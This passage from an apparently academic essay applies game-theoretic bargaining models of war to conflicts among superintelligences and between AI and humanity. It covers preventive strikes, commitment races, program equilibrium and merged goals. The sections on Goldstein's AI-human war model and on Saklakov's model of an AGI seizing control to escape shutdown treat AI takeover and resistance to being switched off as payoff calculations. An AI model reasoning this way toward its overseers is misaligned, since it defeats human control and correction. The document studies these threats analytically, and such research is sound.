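A settlement may also fail because the prize cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepted that indivisibility could cause a war in principle but doubted that it often does, because one side can pay the other or give way on a different issue. The two can also take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts without a war. Two princes could have taken turns on the throne,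 but nobody in Spain would have tolerated it. Fearon concluded that the obstacle usually lies in domestic politics rather than in the prize itself.

Powell added that even if nobody can divide the prize or pay for it, the sides can hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 and 0.3. Both prefer the lottery, even if they like to gamble. But whoever loses the lottery has nothing and can still start a war, which is worth 0.5 to A or 0.3 to B. Powell therefore classed indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now.

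This matters for superintelligences because they may want things that cannot be shared. For example, only one of them can be a singleton. They would probably be better than human diplomats at devising side payments and fair lotteries, and they might not have a public that rejects a compromise. But the loser of a lottery for control of everything would have an enormous incentive to ignore the result, and greater intelligence alone would not make its promise to accept the result more believable.

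Rivals may also be unable to trust each other because one of them is about to become much stronger, which is a common motive for striking first. Powell described a problem that can arise even when power is stable. If peace lasts only while both sides stay heavily armed, it may use up more resources than a war that removes the threat. Suppose permanent defences would take the equivalent of 0.12 of the prize from each of A and B, and the winner of a war would no longer need any. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, A would prefer peace only if it got more than 0.62 of the prize, and B only if A got less than 0.58, so they would fight. Superintelligences that needed few resources to defend themselves would have a much better chance of peace.

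### Goldstein on AI and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI with roughly human abilities. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of the resources. With even odds and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any share for the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. (His general formula gives (1 − p)(1 − d) as the upper end of the range, but this is the rival's share. The upper end should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).)

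Goldstein nevertheless thought that war between humans and AI was relatively likely. The two sides would probably disagree about who would win. Tests of AI ability are poor guides to military strength, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Rapid growth in AI abilities would also make it hard for humans to trust an AI to keep its side of a bargain.

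His third reason is that the two sides may lack focal points, conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to respect without explicit agreement. Human armies have stopped at rivers and coastlines, and have refrained from using gas or nuclear weapons. These limits depend partly on each side having something similar to protect. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

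Goldstein illustrated this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither side wants to take advantage of the other's restraint, because 0.4 is better than 0.3. But each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so too.

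Talking to each other may not solve this kind of problem, known as a stag hunt, as easily as Fearon thought. In Goldstein's payoffs, an AI that has decided on total war gets 0.3 if the humans hold back and only 0.1 if they do not, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends. A promise is therefore weak evidence that a rival will hold back, at least between enemies who already distrust each other.

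Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and property and contract rights that would let AIs trade with humans. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. He takes another proposal from the physicist Leo Szilard: publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster of equal value.

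One reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that AI would stay near human level for long. Another pointed out that the model treats AI and humanity as two unified parties, although neither is likely to be unified. Goldstein replied that he had discussed how AIs might come to act together, and that his argument requires only that one AI or a group of AIs become powerful enough to compete with states. A third reader thought that an AI might be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane.

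Only the second of these objections clearly carries over to rival superintelligences. Goldstein set aside systems dramatically stronger than humans because the model doesn't apply to a person stepping on an anthill. That problem comes from the gap in power, and two superintelligences could be very evenly matched. They would be able to negotiate and would probably have similar things to protect, such as computing hardware and power supplies, so they might find focal points more easily than humans and AIs would. Differences in reasoning would also be less likely to make them disagree. Goldstein's worries about rapid growth and bluffing apply equally to them.

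### The Center on Long-Term Risk on AI conflict

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni defined a conflict as costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred. They considered whether AGIs might fail to avoid costly conflicts, and whether some conflicts that humans would find terrible might not be costly to the AGIs.

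The second claim describes the last row of the hostility table. If each AI values its rival's losses as much as its own gains, there may be no outcome that both prefer to war. The Center's series therefore recommends research into how AIs might acquire spite or a taste for risk during training, and how developers could prevent this.

For the first claim, the series separates causes of war that better technology might remove from those it might not. AIs that could prove what they know and credibly commit themselves would avoid many of the wars that Fearon described. But AIs racing one another may think it too risky to adopt such methods early, and proving anything useful about a very complex mind may take too much computation. Even perfect disclosure and commitment would not be enough for AIs that want conflict or fail to coordinate on one of several possible settlements.

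One possible remedy is to build AIs that try to do what their overseers want, which the series calls intent alignment. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), also by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that this would not be sufficient. A well-meaning AI might misunderstand which compromises its overseers would accept, or be stuck with a bad bargaining strategy and no time to consult them. The post adds that alignment may not be necessary either, since developers might make an AI less spiteful even if they got its other goals wrong.

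In an earlier article on the same problem, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges argued that developers cannot safely leave the AIs to solve it. He thought developers could build separate but compatible systems, or a single joint system. The joint system seemed better to him from an altruistic point of view, but he saw weak reasons why developers might prefer separate ones.

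One objection to this work is that sufficiently advanced AIs may be extremely good at cooperating. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, called this the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible for mature superintelligences with plenty of time, and the Center's worry about early races applies less to them. But a strategy that an AI adopts during a race could remain in force long after the race ends. Another objection is that AIs that cooperate well could also collude against humans.

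Powell considered coordination failure a weak account of war without an explanation of why rational agents would end up in one stable outcome when another is peaceful and better for everyone. The Center could answer that two AIs might each commit to a different settlement before learning what the other has done. They would have to act in haste, which a superintelligence might do if it expected to gain by committing first.

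### People outside the deal

The bargaining model counts only what a settlement is worth to the two sides that could fight. Fearon notes that European princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and the model leaves out what the inhabitants thought about it. In 1938, Britain and France postponed a war by letting Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, whose government was not at the Munich conference.

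Two superintelligences could make a similar deal over the suffering community. Suppose the community's AI offers its neighbour 69% of the disputed star systems instead of 60%, in return for a promise never to interfere with the slaughter lines. If the neighbour cares more about the extra systems than about the victims, both sides prefer this to war. The settlement could still be deeply unjust, and anyone who thinks the neighbour is required to rescue the victims will say it had no right to make that promise.

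Refusing the deal would not necessarily help the victims, since a war might kill them too. But the two AIs can find the bargaining range without asking whether the victims would be better off with the deal or a war. A third superintelligence that objected to the lines could demand better terms for the victims by threatening to upset the agreement. The victims cannot threaten anyone, so the terms will reflect their interests only if an AI with enough power cares about them.

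## Striking first against a rival that may become dangerous

A settlement that two rivals prefer to war today may be worth little if one of them will soon be strong enough to break it. The other may then consider attacking while it still can.

Suppose the suffering community's AI, which has never attacked anyone, aims weapons at a neighbour and starts jamming its sensors. If the neighbour struck now because it believed an attack was imminent, that would be pre-emption. Suppose instead that the AI is only redesigning itself and will probably be much stronger in a year. Striking it now to stop it from becoming able to attack later would be prevention.

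In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes advised people to master others before they become a threat, and to continue until nobody left is strong enough to be dangerous. He called this anticipation. He thought even people who would happily live within modest limits have to do it, because some others enjoy conquest and those who only defend themselves will not last. By this argument, a superintelligence has no reason to stop before it becomes a singleton, since any rival it leaves alone might grow. Kant's remedy was instead to make one's neighbours join a common legal order.

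### What counts as an attack

Walzer wanted a test that would allow some first strikes, but not all those Hobbes would allow. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he held that one may strike first if the rival clearly intends harm, is actively preparing in a way that makes this intention dangerous, and would become much more dangerous if one waited. A rival that is merely growing stronger does not meet this test. He thought Egypt did in June 1967, when Israel attacked it after it had massed troops near the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.

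People often distinguish pre-emption from prevention by how soon the attack will come. Steven Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, preferred to ask whether the rival has committed itself to a course that it cannot practically reverse. This would be a better test for superintelligences. An AI that will decide in an hour whether to launch a cyberattack has not yet committed itself, even if the attack would take only a second. A weapon launched from another star might take decades to arrive, but if nobody can recall it, the attack has begun and the target may intercept it.

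The United Nations Charter allows states to defend themselves only "if an armed attack occurs". McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, observed that waiting may once have seemed reasonable because a state could often still defend itself after the first attack. A superintelligence might not survive a first attack by another, which makes a strict rule of waiting hard to accept. But the same risk would tempt it to strike on much weaker evidence of a threat.

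### Who would be liable

McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, asked what could justify the killing that prevention involves. Someone who wrongfully threatens another person can become liable to attack. This means he has lost his right not to be attacked, so a necessary and proportionate attack does not wrong him. Liability can begin long before the threatened act. Suppose someone is considering a murder, and this alone raises his intended victim's risk of being murdered from nearly zero to 10%. If killing him now is the only chance to stop him, McMahan thought that the harm should fall on him rather than on his intended victim, because he created the danger.

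Leaders' liability for planning aggression rarely helps to justify preventive war between states, because the strike mostly kills soldiers, who may know nothing about the plan. The problem would be smaller with a superintelligence that both made the plan and controlled the weapons. However, an AI that has planned nothing is not liable for what it might decide next year, and the humans and digital minds who depend on its hardware are not liable for it either.

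To justify killing people who are not liable, the attacker must prevent much more harm than it causes. Suppose a strike would certainly kill 1 million such people and remove a 5% risk of a war that would kill 10 million. It would save 0.05 × 10 million = 500,000 lives in expectation, half as many as it would kill. McMahan concluded that prevention would need to avert nearly apocalyptic harms, and is therefore seldom if ever justified on this ground. Wars between superintelligences might well be apocalyptic, so preventive strikes between them could meet this condition more often.

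### If everyone had the right

The usual argument for preventive war assumes that the war protects something worth protecting and that fighting now is better than fighting later. In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban thought that if most states generally followed a rule allowing war on these grounds, they would fight far too often. They would go to war over new weapons, alliances and troop movements, which are part of ordinary politics. Honest observers would also disagree about how dangerous a rival was, since even the rival's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years.

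Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, noted that in 2002 the United States adopted a policy of striking first against rivals that might become dangerous, which it called pre-emption. The United States claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. It invaded Iraq the next year, and by March 2004, as Luban observed, it was clear that Iraq had no large arsenal of weapons of mass destruction.

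A general right of prevention also creates threats. If A may attack B whenever it judges B dangerous, B cannot predict when A will attack, so A is a danger to B. B may therefore attack A under the same right, which makes B a danger to A and gives A a justification it lacked at the start. Each is now a legitimate target, although neither has done anything except claim that right.

Luban argues that a right to strike first is itself a threat, even though its holder may never use it, because when survival is at stake there is little difference between what a state is permitted to do and what it would be prudent to do. A also cannot escape the problem by having better values than B, because B has reason to fear a strike from A whatever A's values are.

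Lee described three ways one preventive war leads to others. It sets a precedent that makes the next one easier to start, and it gives aggressors a pretext. It also weakens deterrence, because threatening to punish a rival deters it only if it can stay safe by behaving well.

Luban nevertheless accepted a narrower right of prevention against rogue states that pose a serious threat. Hitler, for example, had glorified violence throughout his career and was rearming Germany, so Britain and France did not have to guess at his intentions. Luban gave this right only to the state under threat, and only against physical dangers to its people and territory. Lee doubted that such restrictions would help much, because applying them still takes a controversial judgment that is prone to bias, while a rule against using force first is much easier to apply.

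The AI that causes suffering within its own territory would not count as a rogue for doing so, unless there was evidence that it was likely to attack its neighbours.

### War from fear alone

Two AIs can end up at war even though each would prefer that neither attack, as in Goldstein's game of limited and total war. These are his payoffs, multiplied by ten:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
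| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A expects a payoff of 4q from holding back and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from striking. Holding back is therefore better for A only if q is more than 0.5.

The required confidence rises with the damage a first strike can do. If being struck while holding back were worth −8 instead of 0, A would need to be 90% sure that B would hold back. This helps explain the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other side less safe. For example, if A built a shield against retaliation, B would have more reason to expect A to strike.

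The economist Thomas Schelling called the resulting problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

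An invented example shows how a small suspicion could grow this way. Each AI will strike unless it is confident enough that the other won't. Neither knows how vulnerable the other is, so each thinks the other's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. At first, B sees a 5% chance that A will strike. B will therefore strike if its threshold is above 95%, which A thinks is 10% likely. B can work this out, and it knows that A will now strike if A's threshold is above 90%, so it sees a 20% chance of attack. The risk then rises to 40%, to 80% and finally to certainty, so both attack.

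If both AIs knew that neither could need more than 90% confidence in the other to hold back, the original 5% suspicion would have had no effect, because each would still be 95% sure of its rival. Making each side able to survive a first strike is therefore a good way to prevent this kind of war. Greater intelligence might not help, because superintelligences could follow the argument to the end, while human leaders may stop reasoning after a step or two.

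Shue thought that an established rule against striking first reverses the process. If attacks are rare, A can safely wait, which makes it safer for B to wait too. Such a rule cannot stop an agent that attacks out of greed or hatred, but it removes the fear of being attacked because one did not strike first.

He made an exception for what he called predatory terrorists, who will try to kill their enemies whatever those enemies do. Announcing a plan to strike them first does not make them more dangerous. But if the attacker targets too broad a group, others will fear they are next and begin to behave like predators. Few superintelligences would be predators in this sense. Even a paperclip maximizer that wanted the whole universe would not launch an attack it expected to lose, so its rivals could still influence its behavior.

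### When power is about to shift

Preventive war can also be tempting when both sides understand each other's intentions. Suppose D and R are dividing resources worth 1 in each of two periods. D would win a war now with probability 0.8, but R is growing, so D's chance of winning would fall to 0.2 in the second period. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

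If D attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, R can give it at most 1 in the first period. In the second period, R could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will leave D no more than 0.3. Peace is worth at most 1.3 to D, so D attacks.

War is bad for R too, since R expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from it. If R could bind itself to leave D 0.6 in the second period, D would get 1.6 from peace and R 0.4, so both would be better off than in war. But this is another commitment problem, because by then R will be able to get 0.7 by fighting, so D has no reason to believe the promise.

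Whether D does better by fighting depends on how far power shifts. If D would still win with probability 0.4 in the second period, it could keep up to 0.5 in that period's bargain, and peace could be worth 1.5, as much as war. Larger losses from fighting have the same effect. If each side lost 0.2, war and the best available peace would both be worth 1.4 to D.

A superintelligence that improves itself quickly would make this problem especially severe. When a state builds up its army over ten years, its rivals have time to renegotiate, form alliances or catch up. An AI that doubled its abilities in a week might leave its rivals a single chance to act. The growing AI would have good reason to slow down, because if it limited its growth so that D kept a 0.4 chance of winning, it could get about 0.5 from peace instead of 0.3 from war. But it would have to prove that it had slowed down, and software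 improvements might be much harder for a rival to see than new weapons.

### An AGI and the people who can switch it off

Saklakov modelled a similar decision between an AGI and a single human authority in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026). The AGI receives a reward r at each step it runs, and values each step's reward at γ times the previous one. The authority shuts it down with probability p at each step. The AGI can also seize control, which always succeeds in the model. It then loses C and the current step's reward, but no longer risks shutdown.

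Cooperating is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)) to the AGI, and seizing control is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C, where r is the reward per step, γ is the discount factor, p is the chance of being shut down at each step if it cooperates, and C is what it loses by fighting. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AGI attacks if C is below about 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it attacks only if C is below about 3.74. With γ = 0.5, it never attacks, even if p = 0.5 and C = 0.

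Saklakov then let the authority respond. He argued that if the AGI loses nothing by fighting, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because the authority will foresee the attack and shut the AGI down first. If the AGI would lose by fighting, both can leave each other alone. (When it neither gains nor loses, peace is still an equilibrium in the usual sense, since neither side can do better by changing its own move. But it is fragile, and Saklakov was right not to rely on it.)

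The result depends heavily on the assumption that an attack always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AGI with nothing, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 it would need a success rate above 50.25 / 99, or about 51%, even with the cost of attacking set to zero. A superintelligence attacking an equal might not reach that rate.

The model also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, although the authority could change it. If the authority convinced the AGI that the risk was 0.1% per step instead of 1%, cooperating would be worth about 91, and the AGI would attack only if the cost was below about 8. The power to shut down the AGI is therefore both a protection and a reason for the AGI to attack. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) reports a related argument by the philosopher Totschnig that even a short period in which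 humans and an AGI can destroy each other could push them into war.

Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but he admits that working out what an advanced AI would gain by fighting may take an impossible amount of computation. An authority that couldn't work this out might shut down an AI that had no wish to attack. He also conjectures, without proof, that among several AGIs, a single one with something to gain from taking over could destabilise the rest.

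### Deterrence by sabotage

States may soon face this problem over AI itself, since one state's AI project could threaten others long before it produces a weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each major power refrains from a bid for superintelligence because it expects the others to sabotage the project. They compared this to the Cold War's nuclear balance and said they were not recommending attacks on anyone's facilities.

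*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can see what the others are building and disrupt it.

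*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that this will last. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, the only threat left would be ballistic missiles, and relying on it would be dangerously unstable. A superintelligence that had copied itself to many hidden places would pose the same problem, because its rivals could stop it only with a very large attack, if at all.

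MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state threatens to act against research that might make an attack possible later, rather than to retaliate after an attack. This is a standing threat of preventive action, so Luban's objections apply to it. The states would have to agree on which projects are too dangerous, and each would have a reason to see more danger in its rivals' projects than in its own. Sabotage may also no longer work once a project has succeeded, so a state that is unsure has a reason to act early.

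States might hold back from building superintelligence because they fear their own projects, even if nobody sabotages them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose whether to pause or race to superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and don't think a catastrophe would be much worse than losing, both race. If they fear catastrophe more, each may be willing to pause, but only if it trusts the other to pause too. If they fear it enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Two superintelligences might reason similarly if rapid self-improvement could corrupt their goals, but if only one of them faced this risk, the other would have little reason to stop.

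### Reassuring a frightened rival

The rising side can also try to remove the motive for attacking it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their independence. They focused on a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a state get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They considered it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but thought that a rival who believed it was possible might start a war to prevent it.

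In the basic model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to fight. If there is no war, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 10 by exploiting its advantage, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 5 in a preventive war. The United States could destroy resources worth 4 to show good faith, but its rival would learn nothing from this, because an aggressive United States would also give up 4 to avoid the war and then gain 10. A penalty for breaking a promise not to exploit the advantage works better, but only if it is large enough. An aggressive United States would still gain 6 by breaking the promise if the penalty were 4, but would lose 2 if it were 12. With the larger penalty, both types would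 keep the promise, so the rival would not need to know which one it faces.

Ordinary penalties for breaking a promise to an adversary would probably be too small. American voters might not punish a president for doing so if the country gained by it, and a state that dominated the world would have little to fear from foreign disapproval. Patell and Guest therefore considered holding valuable assets in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But powerful AI might make the United States so rich that it no longer cared about the chips, or so strong that it could take them back.

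They also discussed weapons that cannot fire unless their owner is under attack. A rival would have to be sure that the owner had no significant number of weapons without this restriction and could not trick the sensors. Geographical limits are simpler, because a weapon only needs to detect its own location. A switch could also automatically cut power to military data centres after their owner strikes first, although an enemy could try to trigger it with false evidence of a strike.

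Even a sincere promise may not last, because power can change the people who hold it, and different people may hold it later. Superintelligences might be less prone to such changes, since an AI has a reason to preserve its final goals. But its rival would need to know what those goals are, and that the AI will not build a successor with different ones. Some reassurances could also backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are close.

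Patell and Guest argue that uncertainty makes it easier to dissuade a rival from attacking, because the rival may doubt that the advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would exploit it. The example of shifting power supports them. Peace can give D up to 1.9 if R doesn't grow, and up to 1.3 if it does. If R grows with probability s, the best available peace is worth 1.9 − 0.6s to D, which is more than the 1.5 from attacking when s is below two-thirds. R can therefore avert an attack without convincing D that it will never be dangerous, but it has to make large concessions while it is still the weaker side.

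## How mutual restraint can be made to hold

Concessions can keep the peace for a while, but two superintelligences that will coexist for a long time need a reason to keep holding back. The simplest reason is that they will deal with each other again, so an AI that betrays its rival today may lose more from the hostility that follows than it gains.

Suppose A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma round after round. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both intervene. If only one intervenes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each holds back until the other intervenes, then intervenes in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

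Whether the threat works depends on δ, the weight each AI puts on the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ..., or 3 / (1 − δ). Betrayal brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which holds when δ is at least 0.5.

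A superintelligence that expects to exist for billions of years might care about next year nearly as much as this year. But δ also falls if the game may end soon. A perfectly patient AI that sees a 60% chance of the relationship ending before the next round has a δ of 0.4, so it will betray its rival. If both know which round is the last, restraint fails completely. Neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by intervening in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

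Under a grim trigger, a single mistake also ends peace for good. If each round brings a 1% chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, peace will last about 100 rounds on average. The AIs could instead retaliate for only two rounds and then make peace, but δ would have to be at least 0.62. Eliaz (2003) describes someone who works out that an opponent is using a grim trigger and that the best reply is to cooperate in every round, but who worries that a superior will shorten the report to "The opponent always cooperates". Anyone who believed the short version would think they could attack without retaliation. A superintelligence whose parts summarise things for one another could make the same mistake.

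### When a betrayal can finish the rival

All this assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. The following extension, which drops that assumption, is an original calculation.

Suppose a betrayal destroys the rival with probability s. The betrayer gets 5 in the round of the attack, as before, and then 4 a round if the rival is destroyed or 1 a round if it survives. Betrayal is then worth 5 + δ(4s + 1 − s) / (1 − δ), and restraint is at least as good only if δ ≥ 2 / (4 − 3s).

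| Chance that a betrayal destroys the rival (s) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 |
| 2/3 or more | None |

At s = 2/3, an attacker can expect 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3 points in each later round, the same as under peace, and it keeps the 2 extra points from the first round. Greater patience doesn't deter the attack, because a more patient AI also gives more weight to the later rounds without its rival.

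A and B could lower s by keeping copies of themselves far apart or hiding their weapons. They could also make victory less attractive by trading with each other. If they trade so much that the winner would get only 3 a round without its rival, the threshold at s = 0.5 falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and a patient enough AI will hold back at any s below 1. Neither remedy is much help to an AI too weak to ever retaliate. If s is rising because one side is growing, the other still has the usual motive for a preventive strike.

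### Programs that read each other

People have to judge a promise by the other person's record and interests. Software can, in principle, show how it will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then makes a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The best-known example, which *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces back to work from the 1980s, takes four lines:

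```
if other_program == this_program:
    hold_back()
else:
    intervene()
```

If A and B both submit this program, the two copies match and each AI gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program intervenes, and A gets 1 at best. Restraint is therefore stable even if the two AIs meet only once.

But reading each other's code does not guarantee peace. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a pair of programs that play an ordinary equilibrium is also a program equilibrium. If B's program intervenes whatever code it reads, A can do no better than to intervene as well.

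The four-line program is also "fragile", as Oesterheld writes in *Robust program equilibrium* (2019). An extra space in A's copy would be enough to start a conflict, and AIs from different makers would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

A more flexible program, called FairBot, holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back. This looks circular when two FairBots meet, since each needs a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves the problem. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Two FairBots can prove that if their mutual restraint is provable, both will hold back. They can therefore prove that both will hold back, so both do.

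Finding such proofs might be hard for complicated programs. Oesterheld proposed a program that holds back with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. He compared it to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the other player's last move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a 5% chance of stopping at every step, so it lasts about 20 steps on average. A program that always intervenes gets an average of only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against this one, instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

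With three AIs, each program has to simulate two others. If each program has a 5% chance of acting without running simulations, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones. The tenth generation would then contain about 600 simulations, and the number would keep growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this a hydra. The programs could avoid it by using the same random numbers. Simulations of the same program at the same depth would then be identical, so no program would need to run them twice.

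### Proving which program is running

A could show B a peaceful program and run a different one. Human contracts are similar in structure to these programs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, which each party undertakes to honour if the other does. But a court can enforce a contract, while A's program commits A only if A cannot replace it after B has read it.

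B may not need to understand everything about A. If all of A's weapons need a signal from one small chip, B could inspect the chip and the program on it. The hard part would be showing that A has no weapons that work without the chip, and B's search for hidden weapons could look a lot like preparation for an attack.

Inspection can also reveal secrets, since an AI that reads its rival's code may learn how to break into it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* treats program equilibrium as an extreme case of what transparency and commitment can achieve. As the title suggests, agents can also make disclosure conditional. A could commit to opening its systems only if B opens its own. This keeps A from opening its systems without seeing B's, but it doesn't protect A if B is better at exploiting what it reads.

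An AI could also make its promises credible by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it no longer has a reason to reward her, and if she foresees this, she will treat it badly. The AI would achieve its original goals better if it rewrote itself to hate breaking its word. This works only if others can see at least part of its goals.

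The same method can make threats believable. If s is 0.5, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.80. But if a victim that survived an attack would retaliate fiercely enough to leave the attacker with −2 a round instead of 1, the attacker could expect only 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 in each later round, and the threshold would fall back to 0.50. An ordinary victim might not carry out a retaliation that also ruined itself. One that had made itself want revenge would, but this desire would be disastrous after a false alarm.

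Miller and colleagues admit that self-modification could also make trust harder. An AI that cheats and then rewrites itself to be honest can win new partners quickly, so it has less reason to protect its reputation. An AI might also have hidden a mechanism that restores its old goals once it is safe to do so. In their opening story, the AI searches its own code for such a mechanism because it may not remember what its past self did.

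### Racing to commit

Being able to make binding commitments can itself cause a conflict. Take the payoffs that Eliaz gives for the game of chicken:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A commits itself to insisting and B finds out in time, B will yield, because yielding gets it 1 and insisting would get it 0. A then gets 4. But B can do the same to A, so each wants to commit first, perhaps before looking at what the other is doing. In *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, warned that agents in this position may commit hastily and regret it. If each AI thinks the other is less than 50% likely to have committed, each expects to do better by committing without looking, so both commit and get 0.

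Greater intelligence may not remove this danger. An AI that thinks longer will make better commitments, but it will make them later. Studying its rival could even leave it worse off, since an AI known to respond sensibly to threats is easier to threaten.

One defence is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If B insists on 4 when each could have had 3, A can refuse with a probability slightly above 25%. B then expects slightly less than 0.75 × 4 = 3, so it gains nothing by insisting. A expects about 0.75 instead of the 1 it would get by always yielding, a small loss that protects it from later demands. This works only if the two AIs have similar ideas of what is fair. If each thinks it deserves 4, each will see the other's honest claim as bullying.

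### Making one goal out of two

A and B could avoid both betrayal and races by replacing themselves with a single agent that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. This agent would maximize w times A's score plus (1 − w) times B's, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. People who discuss AI sometimes call this a value handshake.

When the two want different things, the choice of weight may hardly matter. In the earlier example, A values all the energy at 9 points and all the metal at 1, while B values them the other way round. The merged agent gives the energy to A's project if 9w is more than 1 − w, and the metal to B's project if 9(1 − w) is more than w. Both conditions hold at any weight between 0.1 and 0.9, so each side gets its 9 points.

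If A and B need the same energy for different projects and every unit counts equally, a small change in the weight can move all the energy from one project to the other. The merged agent gives it all to A's project at w = 0.51 and all to B's at w = 0.49. The split is less extreme if the first units matter most. For example, if each side's score is the square root of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A 69% of the energy and B 31%.

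Directly opposed goals cancel out when they are added together. If A wants as little suffering as possible and B wants as much as possible, an agent that gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4 has a net weight of 0.2 against suffering, so it would close every slaughter line. B would agree to this only if it got something else it wanted, so the two would have to negotiate what the agent does rather than just add up their goals.

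The weights also have no meaning until A and B put their scores on a common scale. B could double all its scores without changing its preferences, but the merged agent would then count B's goal twice as heavily. A and B could set each side's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, although an AI with modest goals might object that this treats its small wishes as equal to its rival's enormous ones.

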